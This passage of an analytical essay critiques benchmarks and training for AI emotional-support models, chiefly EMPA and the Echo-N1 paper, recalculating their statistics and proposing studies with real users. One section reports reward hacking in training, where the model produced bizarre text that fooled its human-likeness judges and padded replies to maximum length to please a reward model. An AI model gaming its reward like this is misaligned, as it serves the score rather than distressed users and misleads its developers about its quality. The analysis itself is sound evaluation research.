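| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28 | 79% to 98% |
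| Kimi K2 | 27 | 74% to 97% |
| Echo-N1, according to the text | 14 | 30% to 64% |
| Echo-N1, according to the case-by-case results | 17 | 39% to 73% |
| Doubao 1.5 | 4 | 5% to 30% |
| Qwen3 32B, the base model | 0 | 0% to 11% |

Echo-N1 appears twice because the paper reports 14 successes in the text but 17 in the case-by-case results. On either count, the model's long-run success rate could be well below or well above half.

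The base model failed all 30 cases, but it might still pass some cases in the long run. A model with a long-run pass rate of 11% would have about a 3% chance of failing 30 in a row (0.89³⁰ ≈ 0.03).

Still, the difference between the base model and Echo-N1 is too large to be luck. On the same cases, Echo-N1 passed at least 14 that the base model failed, and failed none that the base model passed. If training had made no difference, a result this one-sided would occur about once in 8,000 tries. The top three models, however, are too close to rank by the number of cases they passed.

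The intervals are calculated as if the 30 cases were drawn at random from the full collection, but Zhang and colleagues chose them to balance needs and topics. The intervals also leave out variation between runs. The case-by-case results list one conversation for each model and case, and the client, director and judge might all behave differently in a second run. Belli and colleagues recommend two conversations with each of 100 simulated users, and SIM-VAIL ran three with each of its 30 simulated users.

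Results for a single need at one level of difficulty are far less precise, because each rests on only about five cases. Passing all five would give an interval of 57% to 100%, and passing three would give 23% to 88%. The intervals overlap so much that a drop from five passes to three would be weak evidence of a real difference.

Average scores have the same problem. If a model's EPM-Q varied between cases with a standard deviation of 20 points, the difference between its averages on five routine and five challenging cases would have a margin of error of about 29 points. The drops of 15 to 25 points for Seed 2.0 and Kimi K2 on challenging affective cases would fall within that margin.

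With 16 models and three needs, EMPA allows 48 comparisons between routine and challenging cases. Even if case difficulty had no effect, we would expect two or three of these to look statistically significant by chance at the usual 5% level.

The 251 pairs in the test that changed clients' needs also provide less information than 251 independent pairs would, because several can come from the same case. When Zhang and colleagues averaged the results within each case, the fall was about the same, at 1.17 units, but the interval widened from 0.97–1.47 to 0.61–1.86.

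Testing more cases would remove much of this imprecision. Estimating a success rate near 50% to within 10 percentage points takes about 96 cases, and to within 5 points about 384. EMPA's full collection has more than 1,000 cases, so the main obstacle is the cost of running and judging the conversations.

### From a simulated client to a real person

Running all 1,000 cases would precisely measure how models perform with simulated clients, but not whether people with similar problems get better. None of the simulated tests described so far followed up with real people after a conversation.

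*TherapyProbe* (Chandra, Navneet and Zhang, 2026) describes three stages of evidence for mental health chatbots: bench testing with prepared scenarios, a pilot with human participants, and a clinical trial that measures symptoms. It cites a finding that 77% of studies of chatbots based on language models were still at the bench testing stage. Evidence from real users is therefore much less common than evidence from tests without them.

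Some simulations use clinical measures, which can make them look more like clinical trials than they are. Chandra and colleagues describe EmoAgent, which gives simulated users a standard depression questionnaire. The scores indicated worsening symptoms in 34% of simulations. This could help developers find conversations worth examining, but the questionnaire was designed for people reporting their own sleep, appetite and mood, which simulated users don't have.

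Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026) argue in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* that nobody can reliably read a person's mental state from a transcript, even one of a real conversation. Two users may write similar things while one is calm and the other highly agitated. The patients at highest risk sometimes say the least, and someone whose thoughts are very hard to follow may pose no danger to anyone. Harm can also leave no obvious trace in the text, for example if a user loses sleep or withdraws from friends because they spend so much time with the chatbot.

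Morrin and colleagues also point out that harmful spirals often run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks, while most tests last for a few turns or a few dozen. They recommend checking short tests against much longer conversations, including real ones, to see whether early warning signs in the short tests predict later trouble.

They also propose studying people directly. After a short conversation, participants could report how certain they feel about a belief, whether they would consider evidence against it, how agitated they are and how strongly they want to keep chatting. Researchers could then follow up on sleep and behaviour. For rarer and more serious harms, clinicians would report suspected cases and invite patients to donate their transcripts. With consent, researchers could link the transcripts to health records of hospital admissions, medication changes and self-harm.

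Linked records would help researchers estimate how common such harms are, which individual news reports can't do. But the records wouldn't prove that a chatbot caused the harm, because people may use chatbots more when they are already getting worse. Morrin and colleagues therefore also suggest supervised experiments that compare chatbot settings, such as levels of flattery or ways of ending a worrying conversation. They acknowledge that this research would need careful arrangements for consent, privacy and clinical responsibility.

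Researchers could test a benchmark such as EMPA directly by randomly assigning volunteers to support models with different scores, then asking them a few weeks later how they were doing. They could ask someone like the brother whether he had visited his father and how he felt about it. If volunteers who used the higher-scoring models didn't report better outcomes, the score would be a poor guide for choosing between models. Such a trial could compare only the better models, because researchers couldn't ethically give distressed people a model they expected to do harm.

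## What specialised training changed in a model that failed

Echo-N1 is a companion model that the AI start-up NatureSelect presented in December 2025. Zhang and colleagues made it from Qwen3-32B, a general model with 32 billion parameters, and tested both models on EMPA's 30 cases. The base model passed none and scored 14.77 on EPM-Q, while Echo-N1 passed about half and scored 72.57. Zhang and colleagues present these results as compelling evidence that specialised training improves emotional support more than making a model larger does.

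### A failure that wasn't about difficulty

The base model failed the four easy cases as well as the hard ones, and it usually did badly from the start. Conversations in this test could last from 12 to 45 turns. Of the base model's 30 conversations, 17 ended at turn 12 and none reached turn 45.

Because the base model failed the routine cases too, its failures say nothing about whether challenging clients in particular need a specially trained model.

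Zhang and colleagues give two incompatible descriptions of how the base model failed. They compare its behaviour to random noise when discussing the averages, but their plots show nearly all the conversations moving in the same wrong direction, with the client's deficits growing on all three needs. They call this a "pathological strategic fixation", and think the model lectured clients, denied their feelings and discouraged them from acting. The plots are more convincing than the comparison to noise, because the base model's paths were fairly straight.

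But a model with a flowery style could produce the same plot, with a wrong direction on all three needs, without being cruel or lecturing anyone, because EMPA's judge must penalise ornate or formulaic replies on every need at once. Some of the other results fit this explanation better than cruelty. The panel of four judge models gave the base model 52 out of 100, with its weakest marks for natural language (13.7 out of 30). In 58.7% of comparisons between single replies to the same dialogues, Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred the base model's reply to that of Doubao 1.5 Character, although Doubao passed four of the 30 cases and the base model passed none.

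Asking the base model for short, plain replies and rerunning the 30 cases would be an easy check, but Zhang and colleagues don't report trying it. Yang and colleagues did give all their models such an instruction. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model from the same family, then averaged 3.2 out of 5 with average clients, which is mediocre but not the score of a model that harms everyone it talks to.

### How a complete failure scored 14.77

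With EPM-Q's 40/20/40 weights, the published sub-metrics reproduce the base model's score exactly.

| Group | Base model's score | Points towards its EPM-Q | Echo-N1's score | Points towards its EPM-Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 4.37 | 1.75 | 94.48 | 37.79 |
| Efficiency | 25.94 | 5.19 | 34.59 | 6.92 |
| Stability | 19.58 | 7.83 | 69.65 | 27.86 |
| EPM-Q | | 14.77 | | 72.57 |

Almost all of the base model's efficiency points come from path tortuosity, which gives straighter routes a higher score regardless of where they lead. The base model scored 77.74 on this measure and 0.04 on each of the other two efficiency measures. It moved clients away from where they needed to go, but did so fairly directly, which earned it 5.18 points, more than a third of its total.

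The model scored another 4.0 points for average alignment, even though its mean cosine was about −0.4, which means its replies tended to work against the client's needs. A model scores zero on this scale only if its mean cosine is −1. The average client's deficit grew by at least 89%.

Echo-N1 scored 33.93 for path tortuosity, less than half the base model's score, because it took a winding route towards the right place. If the measure gave no credit for moving away from zero, the base model would have scored about 9.6, and its gap to Echo-N1 could have been up to 63 points instead of 58. Giving that credit therefore makes the training look slightly less effective than it was.

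### Fine-tuning on examples made the replies worse

Zhang and colleagues first trained the model to imitate example conversations. They generated some by having one language model play a companion character, often adapted from a book or film, and another play the user. Every five turns, a third model decided whether to change the subject. For the rest, they paired up human annotators to chat for four or five days, so that the examples would include people who had got past small talk. Editors corrected both sets. To stop the model from losing its general abilities, the researchers added instructions, mathematics and computer code to the training data.

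The fine-tuned model followed instructions slightly better and sounded more human on a public benchmark, but it was worse at its intended task. On a private set of emotional conversations, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the fine-tuned model's replies over the base model's only 35.2% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues blame the mix of training examples, which was mostly role-play and only 4.45% high-quality companion conversations. A model trained mostly on role-play will probably reply like a fictional character, and people who are upset rarely want that.

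Fine-tuning also lowered the model's score on a test of conversational basics, such as remembering earlier details and keeping track of who said what. The score fell from 45.45% to 29.09% and recovered only to 34.55% by the end of training. These percentages are consistent with 25, 16 and 19 correct answers out of 55. A net loss of six correct answers is small, but forgetting what a client has said is a serious fault in a support model, and EPM-Q doesn't measure it separately.

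The researchers weren't very concerned about these losses, because they intended the imitation stage only as preparation for reinforcement learning.

### Two judge models as the reward

In the reinforcement learning stage, the model received an existing dialogue and wrote only the next reply. Two specially trained judge models then provided the reward.

The empathy judge compared each reply with a reference answer by Gemini 2.5 Pro and gave it 1 if it was better and 0 if it wasn't. Gemini had graded these reference answers 3 out of 5, which meant they took the right approach but had clear flaws. The human-likeness judge gave 1 if it rated the reply as probably written by a person. The total reward was the sum of the two scores, except that everyday small talk earned only the human-likeness score. The researchers also removed dialogues in which the model already reliably beat the reference,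 since it had little left to learn from them.

The researchers used Gemini to create training examples for the empathy judge. For each dialogue, Gemini inferred what the user was like and wanted, wrote five replies of increasing quality, and rewrote the weaker ones into a model answer. The dialogue's original annotator then checked the results. The judge was trained to give its reasoning and then choose the model answer over the weaker replies. It received no reward for a wrong choice, and a larger reward for a right choice if its reasoning was sound. When the researchers rewarded right choices regardless of the reasoning, the judge's performance on unseen examples soon got worse.

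In a published example, a user preparing for an exam is breaking down from all the memorising. One candidate reply says this must be overwhelming and asks whether the user is still memorising. The other says that just hearing about it causes a headache, calls the work torture and offers to find some instrumental music. The empathy judge scores the first reply 3 and the second 5, even though its instructions describe a 5 as "almost impossible to achieve".

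The judge objects that the question leads the user back to the task, and in this case the objection is fair. But a reward that consistently favoured vivid sympathy over questions would discourage the patient exploration that counsellors want with guarded clients.

After reinforcement learning, Echo-N1's replies beat the base model's in 79.9% of comparisons judged by Gemini. They beat the fine-tuned version's in only 65.9%, even though the fine-tuned version had lost to the base model. Preferences between writing styles aren't always consistent from one pair to another, so these win rates are only a rough measure of progress.

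### Rewards that rose while replies got worse

A model hacks its reward when it learns to score higher without doing what the reward is meant to encourage. Zhang and colleagues encountered this several times, and their account is one of the most useful parts of the project.

The first attempt used leading general models as the reward, and it produced the bizarre replies that such models misclassified as human writing. One published example dismisses morality as a shackle, calls the reader a hero and a light, and ends by repeating the word "you". Gemini 2.5 Pro classified it as human-written with 95% confidence and attributed the repetition to overwhelming emotion.

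The researchers then trained two versions of their own human-likeness judge. The version given only the reply was right on 90.8% of ordinary examples and 90.6% of the bizarre ones. The version also given the conversation did about as well on ordinary examples but was right on only 31.3% of the bizarre ones. However, the reply-only version was useless as a reward because the model learned to write natural-sounding replies that made no sense in context, so the researchers had to use the version that included the conversation.

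Something similar happened with empathy. WorldPM is a reward model with 72 billion parameters that gives each reply a single number (a scalar reward). After further training on the same preferences as the empathy judge, it picked the better reply 98.0% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the judge. It also did better on replies by an unfamiliar model, with 78.3% against 69.0%. But when it was used as the reward for training the support model, it failed within a few steps. WorldPM scored long replies higher, so the support model's replies grew until they reached the maximum length.

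The cause was in the training data, where the preferred replies tended to be longer than the rejected ones. Longer replies were often better, and WorldPM learned to reward length itself. If the brother who sees no point in visiting his father had been the client, a reply listing every feeling he could have would have scored higher than a short one that named his grief.

Comparing each reply with a reference answer delayed the problem from about 3,000 training samples to about 4,000. Replacing the fine-grained score with a simple better-or-worse verdict also delayed it. With the empathy judge, the reward grew steadily without a sharp increase in reply length.

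The empathy judge may not be the only reason for the better result. It was used together with the human-likeness judge, which could itself have discouraged extremely long replies, and the researchers don't make clear whether WorldPM was also paired with it. Still, a judge's accuracy on a fixed set of replies was a poor guide to its value in training, because training pushes a model towards replies that the set doesn't contain.

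### Recounting the successes

The paper's text reports 14 successes for Echo-N1, but the case-by-case results, which the table uses, show 17. Three of the 17 took 40 turns or more, so an earlier turn limit would explain the difference, though this is only a guess.

| Model | Easy (4 cases) | Medium (10) | Hard (11) | Extreme (5) | Total (30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 4 | 10 | 11 | 4 | 29 |
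| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | 10 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Kimi K2 | 4 | 10 | 10 | 3 | 27 |
| Echo-N1 | 3 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 17 |
| Doubao 1.5 Character | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Qwen3-32B, the base model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Echo-N1 passed 10 of the 14 routine cases (71%) and 7 of the 16 challenging ones (44%). Training improved results on both kinds of case, and a gap appeared between them that the base model was too weak to show. The gap is uncertain, because one at least this large in favour of routine cases would occur about one time in eight even if difficulty made no difference.

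The 13 failures show a clearer pattern by client type. All eight failures with defensive clients happened because the conversation ran out of turns. The program stopped four other conversations early, all with receptive clients, including an easy case that even Doubao passed. With defensive clients, Echo-N1 seems to have made no real progress but avoided the serious failures it sometimes had with receptive ones.

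It was also slow. Its 17 successes took 27 turns on average, and Qwen3 235B needed only 16 for the same 17 clients.

Echo-N1 removed only about 40% of the average client's deficit, compared with 85% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If its 17 successful conversations each removed more than about 70%, the other 13 clients must, on average, have ended up worse off than they began. Zhang and colleagues are therefore too generous when they cite Echo-N1's outcome score of 94.48 as proof that it belongs with the leading models on results, if not on efficiency.

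The total net score, which has no upper limit, is what raises the outcome score. Echo-N1 reached 145.6, higher than any model on the later EMPA leaderboard and equivalent to about 1.75 times the length of the client's initial deficit. But the three deficits cannot add up to more than √3, or about 1.73, times that length. So in at least some conversations, Echo-N1 earned more points than the client's deficits added up to, and it must have kept serving one need long after meeting it.

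### Was comfort its strength or its weakness?

Zhang and colleagues praise Echo-N1 for strong resilience on the most challenging affective cases, but a few pages earlier they conclude from the plotted conversations that it has a severe affective shortcoming. They find that it makes progress on understanding the client, and some on helping the client to act, but leaves the client's feelings in deficit. They call this a major bottleneck and recommend more emotional attunement early in the conversation.

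The case results side with the praise.

| Client's dominant need | Cases Echo-N1 passed, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Affective | 8 |
| Cognitive | 6 |
| Proactive | 3 |

All eight of the affective successes brought the client near zero, so they can't have left a large affective deficit. If the shortage is real, it must lie mainly in the failed conversations or in those where comfort wasn't the client's main need. Someone may also have misread the plots. Their axes run backwards, and the researchers' names for two of the quadrants appear to be swapped.

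Echo-N1 did worst when clients mainly needed help to act. This group includes four of the five extreme cases, but Echo-N1 also passed only two of the other six cases in the group, so extreme difficulty doesn't fully explain the poor results.

The reward may be the cause. One of the three principles in the empathy judge's instructions, on motivation, warns against pushing users towards self-improvement and against "steering the user toward a specific objective". But EMPA's proactive category gives its highest credit for removing whatever stops a client from acting. Training a model to satisfy this judge would have done little to encourage that.

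The training format would have made this worse. Echo-N1 was trained only on single replies to finished dialogues, so it was never trained to detect when twenty turns of sympathy had stopped helping. Zhang and colleagues list this as a limitation and want future training to use live conversations with simulated users. That seems a better way to fix Echo-N1's timeouts than more attunement, which could easily prolong the comforting.

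### Do challenging cases need specialised training?

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 235B had none of Echo-N1's training. Of the 16 challenging cases, Gemini passed 14, Qwen3 235B passed 15 and Echo-N1 passed 7. A model can therefore handle the difficult clients in this test without a separate stage of training for emotional support.

It may still need relevant training. Developers train general models extensively on what people prefer, and people often bring their troubles to these models, so the training probably includes plenty of emotional conversation. Gemini isn't untrained, though it hasn't had specialised training on this subject.

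Zhang and colleagues argue that training matters more than size by comparing Echo-N1 with Doubao 1.5 Character, which they estimate at more than 200 billion parameters. Doubao passed only four cases, so size isn't enough. But Doubao isn't a neutral example of a large general model, because Zhang and colleagues suggest in *EMPA* that its training leans towards entertainment and light social chat. Their own fine-tuning, which included a lot of role-play, had made Qwen3-32B worse at support. The comparison may show that practice at playing characters is poor preparation for helping people, which is a point about the kind of training, not size.

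The leaderboard in *EMPA* is even harder to explain by size alone. Qwen3 8B scored 12.2, Qwen3 32B 14.8 and Qwen3 235B 89.6. Making the model four times larger added less than 3 points, and making it another seven times larger added 75. If size explained the scores, we would expect a more gradual rise. Llama 3.3 70B is also more than twice the size of Echo-N1 but scored only 38.5. More likely, Qwen3 235B also had better general training, or wrote in a plainer style that the judge didn't mark down.

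A fair comparison would give the same specialised training to a small and a large model from one family. If the large model barely improved, its general training had already provided most of what the specialised training offers. Zhang and colleagues say that reinforcement learning on a 235-billion-parameter model is too expensive for a start-up. They plan instead to fine-tune the large model on examples and then use it to train a smaller one.

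That plan points to a more modest case for specialised training, which I find much stronger than the original one.

A small model is cheaper to run, and a clinic could keep it on its own computers so that transcripts stay on site. For someone who can't use a large model, raising a small one's success rate from zero to about half is a useful gain, even if a large one would do better.

### Difficult clients as training material

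Yang and colleagues tested this more modest case directly, by asking whether better examples could make a small model sturdier with difficult clients.

GPT-5.4, the best performer in the main test, played the supporter in 1,000 conversations with average simulated clients and 1,000 with difficult ones. The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters, on one set, the other, or a mixture of both. The table gives the unweighted average of the ten general scales, each scored from 1 to 5.

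| Training conversations | Score with average clients | Score with difficult clients | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.49 | 2.07 | 1.42 |
| Average clients | 4.75 | 2.56 | 2.19 |
| Difficult clients | 4.78 | 2.75 | 2.03 |
| Mixture | 4.86 | 2.84 | 2.02 |

With difficult clients, the model trained on the mixture slightly outscored Claude 4.6 Sonnet (2.76), while every existing specialised model scored 2.0 or below, so specialised training doesn't have to make a model brittle. Fine-tuning on examples hurt Qwen3-32B but helped Qwen3-4B. The most obvious difference is whose examples each model was trained on.

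Most of the benefit came from training the model to imitate GPT-5.4, regardless of how difficult the clients in the examples were. Training on conversations with average clients raised its score with difficult clients by 0.50, and training on conversations with difficult clients raised it by 0.68, so the harder examples added about 0.18. Training on a mixture of both did best, but the mixture may also have contained twice as many conversations.

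Training also made the drop in scores from average to difficult clients larger, because scores rose more with average clients than with difficult ones. The most persistent problems remained. With difficult clients, the mixture raised engagement only from 1.18 to 1.68 and mood improvement only from 1.10 to 1.42, although the simulator's forced declines in mood limit how far the mood score can rise.

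The main weakness is that the same simulator played the difficult clients in training and in the test, with different profiles but the same ways of being difficult. A model could learn to respond to how this simulator portrays sulking without getting any better with people who sulk in other ways.

Some evidence suggests that counsellors would notice part of the improvement. Yang and colleagues compared their judge model's scores for eight systems with the counsellors' ratings from the laboratory. The rank correlation was 0.76 for avoiding repetition, 0.71 for human-likeness and 0.66 for adapting strategy, the three scales on which the trained model gained most. It was only 0.28 for empathy and 0.23 for helpfulness. All of these figures are rough because they are based on only eight systems.

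General and specialised models also look closer in the counsellors' ratings. Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, the only large general model the counsellors talked to, averaged 3.3 out of 5, and the specialised EmoLLM averaged 3.1. Only three counsellors rated each system, so the 0.2 gap could easily be due to chance.

### One company's model on the same company's test

NatureSelect built Echo-N1, the judges that trained it and the test, half of which it passed. The training reward and the test also have similar categories, since the reward was based on cognitive, emotional and motivational empathy and the test covers cognitive, affective and proactive needs. Even where the details differ, Echo-N1 was trained on ideas about empathy from the same people who designed the test.

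Gemini 2.5 Pro's many roles in the project are a further concern. Echo-N1 was trained to write replies that a judge would prefer to Gemini's. The judge had been trained on Gemini's grades, and Gemini also graded Echo-N1 after its training.

Zhang and colleagues took the precaution of using their own judge models for the reward, so Echo-N1 never trained directly against Gemini's verdicts. The 30-case test also had its usual safeguards, such as requiring evidence for each rating and hiding the scoring criteria from the client model.

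The panel provides a partial outside check. Its average mark rose from 52 for the base model to 75 for Echo-N1. Besides Gemini, the panel had three members, all from other developers. If those three had given both models the same marks and the panel's mark is a plain average, Gemini's mark would have had to rise by 92 points on a 100-point scale. The improvement is therefore almost certainly not limited to Gemini's scoring. It could still reflect a bias that language models share, and Zhang and colleagues mention human evaluation in their conclusion but report no human ratings of Echo-N1's conversations.

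The EMPA leaderboard of March 2026 repeats the base model's earlier score and leaves out Echo-N1, so it doesn't provide a second measurement. Echo-N1's score of 72.57 would have placed it tenth, between DeepSeek V3 and Seed 1.6.

The test may also become less independent over time, because *EMPA* offers its turn-by-turn scores to other developers as a training signal. After what happened with WorldPM, developers who train on those scores should expect the model to learn faults that the scores don't penalise. They could check first for agreement with a client's unfair accusations, since EMPA has no clear penalty for it.

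The quickest way to get a more independent answer would be to swap tests. Echo-N1 and its base model could talk to Yang and colleagues' difficult clients, and the 4-billion-parameter model and its base could take EMPA's 30 cases. The judge in both tests should come from a developer that had no part in training either model. If both trained models kept most of their lead over their base models, they would have learned something about supporting people, not only about one simulator or judge.
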